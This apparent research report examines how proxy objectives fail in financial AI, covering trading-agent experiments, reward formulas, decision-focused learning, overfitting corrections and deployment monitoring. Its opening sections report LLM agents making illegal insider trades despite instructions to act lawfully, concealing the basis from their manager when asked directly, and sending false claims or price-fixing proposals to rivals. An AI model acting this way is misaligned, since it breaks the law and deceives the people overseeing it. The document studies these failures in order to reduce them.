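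Single agents traded about half as often when detection was likely as when it was unlikely. A language model can respond to a written warning, whereas Byrd's spoofing agent could not respond to a fine because its reward did not include one. The threat of closure and deletion had no special effect on single agents, who traded slightly more often when they simply expected to escape detection.

The instruction made a larger difference. Under the threat of closure, single agents traded in 10% of runs when told to act lawfully and refuse to use inside information, 32% when told only to manage the portfolio well, 46% when told to put returns first and 77% when told to pursue the goal even by unethical means. Teams given the same instructions traded in 91%, 97%, 98% and 96% of runs, so telling them to act lawfully did little to prevent this.

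These results combine two different failures. An instruction to put returns first leaves out the law, so a perfect optimiser could follow it and still break the firm's rules. Rewriting the objective can fix that failure. The lawful instruction expressly ruled out the trade, but the agents failed to follow it, and rewriting can't fix that because the objective was already right.

Onyame and colleagues found that team members shared cover stories, but did not establish why teams traded more often than single agents. Splitting the job into roles may contribute, since the last agent receives a colleague's recommendation along with the tip. Both single agents and teams concealed the basis of about 91% of their illegal trades, and nearly always kept up the deception when the manager asked directly.

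Additional training in honesty reduced illegal trading, but the size of the reduction depended on how the goal was worded. The researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, and then had a smaller honest model guide each one as it wrote its own answers. Under the threat of closure, the share of team runs with an illegal trade fell from 91% to 6% with the lawful instruction, but only from 98% to 62% with the instruction to put returns first.

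The percentages may not apply to a real trading desk. All the runs used one scripted scenario, and the models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The labelling is probably sound, since a human checker agreed with the automated judge on all 700 sampled runs.

### Pressure without a script

A threat written into a prompt is a crude version of business pressure. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, August 2026) studied pressure that arose during trading. In its 20 simulations, agents built on 13 leading models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably but no rules on honesty or collusion.

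Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails to one another as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. In one of these emails, an agent proposed that rival operators agree on prices, including $3.00 for water. The speculators studied by Dou and colleagues, by contrast, colluded without communicating.

Li and colleagues found no detectable link between falling revenue and misaligned emails. The odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% range of 0.28 to 2.45. From a starting rate of 12.6%, that range corresponds to a rate of about 4% to 26% under falling revenue. Only 196 emails had enough history for the test, and Li and colleagues say it can't rule out an effect. The result therefore doesn't contradict the insider-trading experiments.

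Three other conditions were linked to misaligned emails. An agent that had recently received one from a rival was more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65). An agent that was low on stock was also more likely to send one (odds ratio 1.58), though this link weakened when other language models did the classifying. The odds of a misaligned email also fell by about 10% every 30 days over the simulated year. None of these comparisons was randomised, so they don't establish causes.

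Much of the misalignment may have been error rather than strategy. False claims made up about 65% of it, and the main judge found no stated intent to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails for which reasoning was available. That reasoning was only a summary, so the judge may have missed some intent. But agents often asserted facts without checking them. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank record the agent could have checked.

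Other simulations suggest that the source of pressure affects deception in some settings but not in others. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that sellers in markets that relied on reputation alone showed similar levels of deception whether they faced higher platform fees, a price war or financial distress. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 variants of tasks with added pressure, and found deception concentrated where an authority gave the agent orders or the agent's tools and files were corrupted. A firm that tests an agent only under the threat of losses could therefore miss the conditions in which deception is most common.

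### Who lets these agents trade?

Professional firms use language models widely but rarely let them trade alone. *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (Bloomberg, May 2026) reports that banks and hedge funds use them to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but keep a person involved when real money is at stake. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reports that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's account.

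Public contests give firms some reason for caution. In Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade American technology shares in each of four two-week contests. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. The contests were short and far from rigorous, but the difference in trade counts shows that a written goal can leave much of the trading strategy to the model.

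Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all launched services in 2026 that let retail customers use AI trading agents. Finder, a consumer-finance publisher, reviewed their terms and found that all five leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. The customer may also write the agent's instructions, so someone with no training in stating a complete objective often has to do it. The launches don't show how many people use the services or how much money the agents control.

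### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Some failures have nothing to do with the objective. An OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Days later, on 22 February 2026, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account.

Finder does not give a technical cause. If its account of the intended tip is right, this was an execution error, because the bot did not do what it intended. A perfect optimiser with the same goal would have sent the small tip. A more detailed reward or a more careful instruction would not have helped, since the existing instruction already prohibited mistakes.

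A limit outside the model could have contained the loss. If the bot had kept its spending money in a separate $100 wallet, the same error would have cost at most $100. Some of the retail services offer this kind of protection. Coinbase gives agents a separate sub-account and lets customers cap the size of trades, and Robinhood requires a separately funded account. But Webull's service connects the agent directly to the customer's main account, and its terms don't describe a separate one.

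## Can a model be trained on the business result itself?

A spending cap limits the damage from bad decisions but doesn't make them better. To improve them, a firm can train its model on a target closer to its goal, such as profit after trading costs. This sometimes helps, but profit is a much noisier signal than forecast error and still leaves out part of the business objective. The firm can instead keep the proxy and limit the harm it can do. Evidence on the first approach comes from historical share prices, bank records and simulated card transactions. Researchers have tested several of the methods for limiting a proxy's harm only on problems outside finance.

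### Accurate forecasts and profitable trades

Suppose a share price moves up or down by 1 each day. One forecaster always predicts no change and is wrong by 1. Another always gets the direction right but predicts moves of 5, so it is wrong by 4. A trader could act only on the second forecaster's predictions, even though its errors are larger.

Economists used to wonder why firms paid for professional forecasts that were often no more accurate than a naive rule. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, measured the profits from using forecasts and found only a very weak relationship between those profits and the usual error statistics. A firm could therefore have good reason to buy a forecast that was no more accurate than the naive rule.

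In a teaching example from The Economics Network, the forecast with the far larger error is the only one of two to pass a statistical test for predicting direction better than chance. Its mean squared error is 44,558, compared with 11.22 for the other forecast. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for a closer link between evaluating forecasts and evaluating the decisions they support. Meteorologists already used this approach, but standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

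### Training on trading profit

Predicting the right direction isn't always enough, because a small gain may not cover the cost of the trade. Bengio (1998), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, therefore proposed training a neural network on profit after costs. The system has two parts. The first gives each asset a score, and the second turns the scores and the current holdings into a new portfolio. The usual approach trains the first part to forecast returns and tunes the second afterwards. Bengio trains them together to maximise

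$$C=\sum_t\left[\log\Big(\sum_i w_{t,i}\,r_{t,i}\Big)+\log\Big(1-\sum_i c_i\,\big|w_{t,i}-w'_{t-1,i}\big|\Big)\right].$$

Here $w_{t,i}$ is the fraction of the portfolio in asset $i$ in month $t$, and $r_{t,i}$ is the asset's value at the end of the month divided by its value at the start. $w'_{t-1,i}$ is the fraction in asset $i$ after the previous month's price changes but before any new trades. The trading cost $c_i$ is 1% for shares and zero for cash. The first term measures growth from price changes, and the second the loss from trading. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the monthly growth factors, so maximising $C$ maximises final wealth on the training data.

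Suppose a portfolio is half in a share and half in cash. The share rises by 10%, so it makes up 52.4% of the portfolio. A forecaster then correctly predicts that the share will beat cash by 0.3% next month. Moving the remaining cash into the share would gain about 0.14% of the portfolio's value and cost 0.48%. Training on forecast error gives a model full credit for this prediction, whereas a model trained on $C$ can learn to leave the portfolio alone unless the advantage is likely to last several months.

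Bengio gives a mathematical argument for joint training. After separate training, no small change to the forecaster reduces its forecast error. But a small change would usually still alter the portfolio, and the settings with the smallest forecast error are unlikely to be exactly the most profitable ones. Adjusting the forecaster for profit can therefore raise $C$ further on the training data, though this doesn't guarantee higher profits on new data.

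Joint training also requires a trading rule that responds smoothly to the scores. Bengio's first rule, based on advice from financial specialists, labelled each share good, neutral or bad. A slight change in a score usually leaves the label unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust the score. A smooth version of the rule solved this and made it possible to train the rule's settings too.

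In experiments on 35 Canadian stocks, Bengio reports better results from training on the financial criterion than from minimising squared forecast error. But *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion* (Dorion and Bengio, 2003) describes a thorough later comparison, by Chapados in 2000, in which the forecasting model did significantly better, although the model trained on decisions matched it under some settings. That comparison used portfolios with a limit on value at risk (a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely).

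The disagreement is partly about how best to use scarce, noisy data. Bengio argues that direct training suits such data because the model doesn't have to rely on a forecast being correct. But forecasting makes more use of each month's data. Ten years of monthly records on 35 shares contain 4,200 returns to predict but only 120 monthly portfolio profits. Shares tend to move together, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

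### A reward for risk-adjusted profit

Many firms would accept a lower average profit if it were steadier, and they often measure this trade-off with the Sharpe ratio. But the ratio describes a whole period, and a reinforcement-learning agent needs feedback after each step. John Moody and Matthew Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio provides that feedback by estimating how much the latest return changes the ratio. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, credit Moody and Saffell with pioneering the direct optimisation of trading policies for financial measures.

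Let $A$ be a running average of past returns and $B$ a running average of their squares. If we ignore the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratio is $A/\sqrt{B-A^2}$. A new return $R$ moves $A$ a small fraction of the way towards $R$, and moves $B$ the same fraction of the way towards $R^2$. Differentiating the ratio with respect to that fraction gives the reward:

$$D=\frac{B(R-A)-\tfrac12 A(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

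The first term in the numerator rewards an above-average return, and the second usually penalises an unusually large move in either direction. Suppose daily returns have averaged 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1%. With returns in percentage points, the reward is 0.91 for a gain of 1% and −1.11 for a loss of 1%. It is 3.75 for a gain of 5%, but only 0.15 for a gain of 20%, because a gain that large greatly increases the estimated variability of returns.

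Most firms would be happy with the 20% gain, so the Sharpe ratio is still a proxy for the business goal. It can also fail to reflect a risk that has not yet caused a loss. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes may earn small, steady profits for years, and its Sharpe ratio will be very high until a crash comes.

Dorion and Bengio tried to train a network on the Sharpe ratio of a whole trading period. Each trade changes the holdings available for later trades, so the training algorithm had to keep every step in memory. The ratio rose very slowly during training, and a second training method seemed to get stuck quickly. They suspected a programming error might be partly responsible, so their results are only weak evidence against the Sharpe ratio as an objective.

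### Training a predictor on its decisions

Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to any prediction that leads to a decision. The model still makes a prediction, but training scores the decision that follows from it. A common score is regret, the extra cost of that decision compared with the best decision in hindsight:

$$\text{regret}=\text{cost}\big(a(\hat y),\,y\big)-\min_a \text{cost}(a,\,y),$$

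where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $a(\hat y)$ is the decision it leads to and $y$ is the outcome.

Suppose a lender breaks even at a default risk of 5%, and a group of applicants has a true risk of 6%. Ordinary training penalizes an estimate of 30% more than an estimate of 4%, because 30% is further from the true risk. But the 4% estimate would lead the lender to approve loans that lose money on average, while the 30% estimate would lead it to reject them correctly. Decision-focused training therefore penalizes the 4% estimate more.

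As with Bengio's first trading rule, a sharp cutoff makes training difficult because a small change in the prediction usually leaves the decision and its cost unchanged. To avoid this problem, researchers use a smooth approximation of the cost or calculate how the best decision changes with the prediction.

Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Decision*, use a particularly simple method for card fraud. They start with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that has learned to predict card transactions. During further training, they treat its estimated probability of fraud, $p$, as the probability of blocking the transaction. The expected value of the decision is then

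$$(1-p)R_{\text{pass}}+pR_{\text{block}}=R_{\text{pass}}+p\,(R_{\text{block}}-R_{\text{pass}}),$$

where $R_{\text{pass}}$ and $R_{\text{block}}$ are the values of passing and blocking that transaction. The records show whether each transaction was fraudulent, so the researchers can calculate both values without any trial and error.

For a transaction halfway up Golgoon and colleagues' size scale, blocking a fraud is worth 0.98 more than letting it through, and blocking a legitimate purchase is worth 0.076 less. Training therefore pushes $p$ up on the fraud about 13 times as strongly as it pushes $p$ down on the legitimate purchase. Because the value is linear in $p$, training on it alone pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, and $p$ stops being a meaningful probability. To limit this, they penalise departures from the original model's estimates.

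They tested the method on a dataset of 24.4 million simulated card transactions and compared it with the original model. Both models used a cutoff that varied with the size of the transaction. The original model achieved 70.4% of the possible improvement over blocking nothing, where 100% means blocking every fraud and nothing else. Decision-focused training raised this to 76.4% and improved the result in all ten repetitions. The gain was worth about $12 per 1,000 transactions.

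Correcting the original model's probabilities, without retraining, produced at most 37% of this gain. The rest came from ranking the transactions better, which a new cutoff can't do. Giving fraud cases more weight in training did harm because it inflated the fraud probabilities, so the model blocked too many legitimate purchases. Focal loss, a standard technique for rare events, led the model to block 31% of transactions when only 0.11% were fraudulent.

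This is good evidence that training on decisions can help when mistakes have very unequal costs, but only within the simulation. The test used new customers from the same years, so the results don't show whether the advantage would last if fraudsters changed their behaviour.

### When a good cutoff is enough

Golgoon and colleagues also tried decision-focused training on public bank data, where it made almost no difference. One task was to predict which customers would leave a bank, and the other was to predict which loans would default. The original model with a calculated cutoff achieved 91.9% of the possible improvement on the first task and 86.0% on the second. Decision-focused training achieved 91.9% and 85.9%.

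With the costs that the researchers assumed, the best rule was to intervene with nearly every customer and every loan. A bank that did this without any model would have done almost as well. The result shows that training on decisions can't help much when the costs already determine the decision, but it is weak evidence that a good cutoff is enough for a lender whose applicants fall on both sides of it.

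Lieli and White's German loans are closer to that situation, and a better cutoff accounted for most, but not all, of the improvement there. A lender can therefore sensibly start by improving the cutoff, using either the break-even formula or a measure such as Expected Maximum Profit, and then see how much profit is left to gain.

### How noise makes profit misleading

An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from $n$ years of data has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, if returns are independent and the true ratio is not very large. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would typically need 16 years of results for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero, and few trading models stay unchanged for that long.

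The problem gets worse when a firm backtests many strategies, meaning it tries them on past data, and keeps the best. If 100 independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured ratios over five years will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5=0.45$. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy will have a measured ratio of about $2.51/\sqrt5=1.12$. Selecting a strategy on the basis of such a chance result is called backtest overfitting.

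David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio to correct for this. Instead of comparing the measured ratio with zero, it uses the ratio that luck alone would be expected to give the best strategy. The formula is

$$\text{DSR}=F\!\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3S+\tfrac{g_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for example), $S_0$ is the expected best ratio without skill, and $T$ is the number of returns. $F$ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1. The denominator adjusts for the skewness of the returns, $g_3$, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and for their kurtosis, $g_4$, which is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the measured ratio less reliable.

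The table shows what this means for five years of daily returns that follow a normal distribution.

| Independent strategies tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio without skill | Ratio needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.19 |

A strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 looks almost certain to have skill if it was the only one tried, but if it was the best of 100, its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.80.

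To use the correction, a firm has to know how many strategies it tried. Ten near-identical versions of a strategy count as fewer than ten independent strategies, and researchers may forget the versions they abandoned. The number is especially unclear when a neural network trains directly on the Sharpe ratio, because training searches through a continuous range of strategies. The firm should therefore calculate the ratio on data that the network did not train on. It should also count every model it tested on those data, because picking the best of them is another search.

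### Six ways to repair a proxy

A firm that can't train on the result it wants can change the proxy or limit how far the model optimizes it. The dampened rewards that made market makers' profits steadier addressed one specific fault. The following repairs are more general, but each assumes something about the true objective.

| Repair | What it assumes about the true objective | Where researchers tested it |
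|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | The designer knows its ingredients and their relative importance | Historical share prices |
| Hard constraint | The designer can state its limits correctly | Recorded prediction-market orders, along with other changes |
| Potential-based shaping | The original reward already matches it | Simulated financial market |
| Worst-case reward | It has a known correlation with the proxy under a reference policy | Non-financial tasks |
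| Discount for uncertainty | It differs from the proxy mainly where estimates disagree | Grid worlds and simulated robots |
| Early stopping | It lies within a known distance of the proxy | Small artificial problems |

### Choosing the weights

The reward proposed by Srivastava and colleagues combines four measures:

$$\text{reward}=w_1(\text{annual return})-w_2(\text{downside risk})+w_3(\text{differential return})+w_4(\text{Treynor ratio}).$$

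Downside risk measures the size of losses and ignores gains. Differential return and the Treynor ratio both divide a return by beta, which is roughly how much the portfolio moves when the market moves by 1%. Differential return uses the average return above a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio uses the annual return above the risk-free rate.

The weights can change which strategy wins. Suppose one strategy returns 20% a year with a downside risk of 15%, while another returns 12% with a downside risk of 5%. If return and downside risk each have a weight of 0.5 and the other terms are left out, the strategies score 2.5 and 3.5, so the cautious one wins. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they score 13 and 8.6, so the aggressive one wins.

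Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of weights and compared their performance on historical data. This is a reasonable way to see how the weights affect performance, but it can't show which weights are right. A firm needs some other standard to choose between the agents, and that standard becomes its real objective. If it picks the weights with the best Sharpe ratio, the Sharpe ratio is its goal. Each combination it tries also adds to the risk of backtest overfitting.

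Combining measures can also create a new loophole. If we ignore the risk-free rate, a strategy with a return of 20% and a beta of 1 has a Treynor ratio of 20%, while one with a return of 2% and a beta of 0.05 has a ratio of 40%. The paper assumes that beta stays well above zero, typically at 0.3 or more, but its agent can bring beta close to zero by taking short positions (bets that a price will fall). A large weight on the last two terms would therefore reward the agent for reducing beta even when this loses most of the profit.

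The paper reports that the agent's profit on Nvidia shares peaked at 42%, compared with 38% for the best competing strategy, and that its largest fall from a peak was 8%, compared with up to 15%. On Broadcom shares, the agent earned 36.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.042, but the paper compares this result with the long-run average of the S&P 500, not with holding Broadcom. It also doesn't compare the four-part reward with a reward based on return alone, so the results don't show that combining the measures helped.

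### Constraints and penalties

A penalty lowers the agent's reward when it does something the firm dislikes, but the agent will still do more of it whenever the extra profit exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 for each share held and the expected gain is 0.10 per share, the agent should buy as many shares as it can. A cap of 100 shares limits the position to 100, whatever the expected gain.

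Penalties make sense when the firm can say what each unit of risk costs, but constraints are better when it knows the most risk it can tolerate or when the law prohibits something outright. Byrd's anti-spoofing reward, for example, penalizes spoofing but could still leave it more attractive than honest trading.

Some methods described as constrained limit only an average. They maximise expected profit subject to expected cost staying below a limit $d$, usually by solving

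$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ E_\pi[\text{profit}]-\lambda\big(E_\pi[\text{cost}]-d\big).$$

During training, the penalty rate $\lambda$ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But an average limit of 100 shares would allow an agent to hold none on 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. If the agent must never hold more than 100, the firm needs software that blocks any order that would take it over the limit.

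Either kind of constraint limits only the behavior it covers. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. For instance, a trading agent with an inventory cap can still bet on prices up to the cap. The evidence from finance for replacing penalties with constraints is also thin, because Lejmi changed several other features of the market maker along with its inventory penalty.

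### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Designers often add intermediate rewards because profit arrives too late to guide learning, but an agent can learn to maximize a poorly designed bonus instead of profit. If it earns a reward of 0.02 for every completed trade and a trade costs 0.015, it can increase its total reward by buying and selling the same share all day.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

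$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a session of $n$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the best policy.

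For a trader, the potential could be the market value of the inventory. Suppose an agent buys a share for 100, sees it rise to 103 and then sells it for 101, with no discounting. Its cash rewards are −100, 0 and 101. The potential goes from 0 to 100, then 103, then back to 0, so the extra rewards are 100, 3 and −103. Adding the two gives the agent rewards of 0, 3 and −2. The total is still 1, but the agent gets useful feedback before the sale.

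The guarantee also creates the method's main limitation: shaping can help an agent learn faster, but it can't correct a reward that sets the wrong goal. If the original reward encourages speculation, the shaped reward encourages it just as much, as in the simulated market of *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

### Planning for a faulty reward

Instead of trusting one proxy, a designer can prepare for a range of possible true rewards. Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under a reference policy. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. With the rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

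$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the agent's average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's behaviour, including the situations it gets into, differs from the reference policy's. The result is the smallest improvement the agent could be making over the reference policy.

Suppose $r=0.6$. An agent with $G=1$ and $\chi^2=1.25$ scores $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so it should beat the reference policy even in the worst case. A second agent with $G=2$ and $\chi^2=8$ scores $1.2-1.6=-0.4$. Its proxy reward is twice the first agent's, but its behavior differs so much from the reference policy's that it could do worse than that policy.

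This approach suits firms that already have a trading rule or scorecard to use as the reference, but the guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy reaches. If the current quoting rule never holds more than 100 shares, its records contain no information about the true value of holding 10,000, and the worst case there is unbounded. In practice, another neural network has to estimate how much the two policies differ. Liu and colleagues found that when this network had too little training, agents were more likely to move into situations that the reference policy never reached.

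They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a plant-watering game and language-model training. It improved worst-case performance compared with an earlier method while remaining competitive on the true reward. A variant assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. This made the worst case easier to interpret, but performance declined when the true reward included features the designer had left out.

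Choosing $r$ would be the hardest part for a firm. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but this doesn't establish how closely the proxy matches the true reward. A lender could estimate $r$ from old loans whose full profit it knows. A trading firm that cares about rare crashes or legal risk would have much less evidence for an estimate.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

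Another response is to trust a reward less when estimates of it disagree. Singha's method trains several estimators of each action's value and also collects reward ratings from several evaluators. It then scores each action as

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimators and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the evaluators. The other symbols are weights that the designer sets.

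If $\lambda=1$, an action with an estimated value of 10 and a weighted disagreement of 4 scores 2. An action with a value of 4 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.67, so the agent chooses it. This could make a trading agent less likely to rely on a price pattern that appears in only part of its data.

The method assumes that estimators disagree most where the proxy is most wrong. This assumption often fails in finance, where many proxies measure the wrong thing precisely. If the label covers only defaults within twelve months, every estimator can rate a loan that defaults in month fourteen as good, and the method would then apply no discount.

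The formula also ranks actions poorly when values are negative, as they often are in trading. An action with an expected loss of 10 and a disagreement of 4 scores −2, while an action with a certain loss of 3 scores −3, so the agent would choose the larger, less certain loss. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values, so a trading firm would need to change the formula.

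The tests used simulated evaluators. In a grid world with traps that gave a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard agent, from about 4,290 to 274 over 100 episodes. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha explains that this drop is intentional, since the traps produced most of the reward. But reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 leaves some doubt about how well the cautious agent performed its actual task.

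### Stopping before the proxy fails

If a proxy is useful at first and misleading later, a designer can stop training in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when to stop. They generated small artificial problems, such as finding a route through a grid, and paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't measure how often a real trading reward would fail.

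They explain this geometrically. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction in the space of policies. The angle $\theta$ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ. Training starts by moving in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, for example because it already takes some action every time it can. Training then has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

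Suppose the current direction of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. In the worst case, its angle with the true reward is $\varphi+\theta$, so the true reward is certain to rise only if $\varphi+\theta$ is below 90 degrees. This is equivalent to $\cos\varphi>\sin\theta$. The designer can't observe the true reward but can measure how much proxy reward each unit of policy change adds, which is proportional to $\cos\varphi$. The rule is therefore to stop when

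$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{size of policy change}}<\sin\theta\times(\text{strength of the proxy reward}),$$

where the strength is the gain per unit of change when training moves straight in the proxy's direction.

If $\theta$ is at most 30 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is at most 0.5. With a proxy strength of 1, training continues through stages where each unit of change adds 1.0 or 0.7 to the proxy reward, but stops before a stage that would add only 0.4. The proxy reward would still be rising at that point, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

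The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every run, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could fall, even if most would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

The protection disappears if the designer underestimates $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle directly when there is a slow or costly way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement. A lender with several years of completed loans could more simply measure their full profit after each stage of training and stop when it begins to fall. It would need to hold back some of those loans for a final test, because choosing the most profitable stage is also a search through noisy results.

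## How is a deployed model checked against the business goal?

A test on old loans can show that a model served the business goal in the past, but customers, prices and competitors change after deployment. A firm therefore has to keep comparing the model's results with the goal, using a measure that was not used to build the model. The example loans and trades below are made up. The evidence on particular methods comes from loan records and simulated environments, and Zillow's exit from house buying is a real case.

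### A monitoring design

The firm should first state the objective and its limits precisely enough that results could show they were not met. For example, a poor year would show that the firm had missed a target of "at least 15 per loan over the life of the loan, with defaults below 6%", whereas "profitable lending" is too vague to test clearly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and aimed mainly at large banks, also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose. It advises comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes in light of the model's objectives and business use.

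The firm then chooses an outcome measure that the model is not trained on. If a lender both trains on and monitors twelve-month default, its monitoring will miss loans that default in month fourteen. Measures closer to the goal usually take longer to observe, so the firm should record the delay and pair the outcome with earlier indicators. Finally, it should track whether the proxy and the outcome are still correlated. The table shows how this could apply to a lender that makes two-year loans and to a market maker.

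| | Lender | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and limits | At least 15 profit per loan, defaults below 6% | Profit mainly from the spread, capped inventory |
| Outcome measure | Realised profit per loan | Spread income and worst losses |
| Delay | Up to two years | A day for spread income, perhaps years for a rare loss |
| Early indicators | Missed first payments, early repayment | Inventory at the close, time taken to sell it |
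| Link to track | Whether low-risk loans still earn the most | Whether higher profit still comes with higher spread income |

### A lender whose default rate stays at 4%

Suppose 4% of a lender's borrowers default, each default costs 900, and each good loan earns 60. A rival then starts offering cheaper loans, and many borrowers repay early to switch. They are still good borrowers, but they pay less interest, so the average margin on a good loan falls to 35.

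| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 4% | 4% |
| Cost of a default | 900 | 900 |
| Margin on a good loan | 60 | 35 |
| Profit per loan | 21.6 | −2.4 |
| Break-even default rate | 6.25% | 3.74% |

The profit per loan has fallen from $0.96\times60-0.04\times900=21.6$ to $0.96\times35-0.04\times900=-2.4$. The same people default as before, so the model's AUC, its accuracy and the match between predicted and actual defaults are all unchanged. Retraining the model on the newest data would not help, because even a perfect default model would not detect the drop in profit.

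The average also hides a change in which loans are profitable. Suppose half the borrowers have a 2% risk of default and half have a 6% risk. The safer borrowers can more easily get a cheaper loan elsewhere, so the margin on their good loans drops from 60 to 11, while the margin on the riskier borrowers' good loans stays at 60.

| | Profit per loan before | Profit per loan after |
|---|---|---|
| Safer half, 2% default | 40.8 | −7.2 |
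| Riskier half, 6% default | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Low-risk loans used to earn high profits, but now they lose money. A manager who saw only the fall in average profit might tighten the cutoff, as lenders often do in bad times. That would remove the riskier half and leave the lender with loans that lose 7.2 each. The design therefore includes a check on the link between proxy and outcome as well as on the outcome itself.

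With defaults at 4%, the lender breaks even at a margin of 37.5 per good loan. It can estimate from past loans how much margin it loses when a borrower repays early. It can then calculate what share of early repayments would reduce the margin to 37.5 and set an alarm well below that share. The alarm could sound within months, long before anyone knows the final profit.

### A market maker whose profit stays at 10,000

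Suppose a market-making agent earns an average of 10,000 a day, 9,000 from the spread and 1,000 from changes in the value of its inventory. A year later it still averages 10,000, but 3,000 comes from the spread and 7,000 from inventory. A report of total profit would show no change, although the agent now earns most of its money from price moves. The desk can see this only if it records profit by source, using the split that Spooner and Savani applied to their agent's reward.

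The 7,000 is also much less certain than the spread income it replaced. If daily gains and losses on inventory have a standard deviation of 40,000, the average over a month of 20 trading days has a standard error of about 8,900, so an average gain of 7,000 could easily be luck. It would take about 130 trading days for such an average to be two standard errors above zero. The desk shouldn't wait that long, because it can see the size of the agent's positions every evening and calculate at once how much they would lose in a sharp fall.

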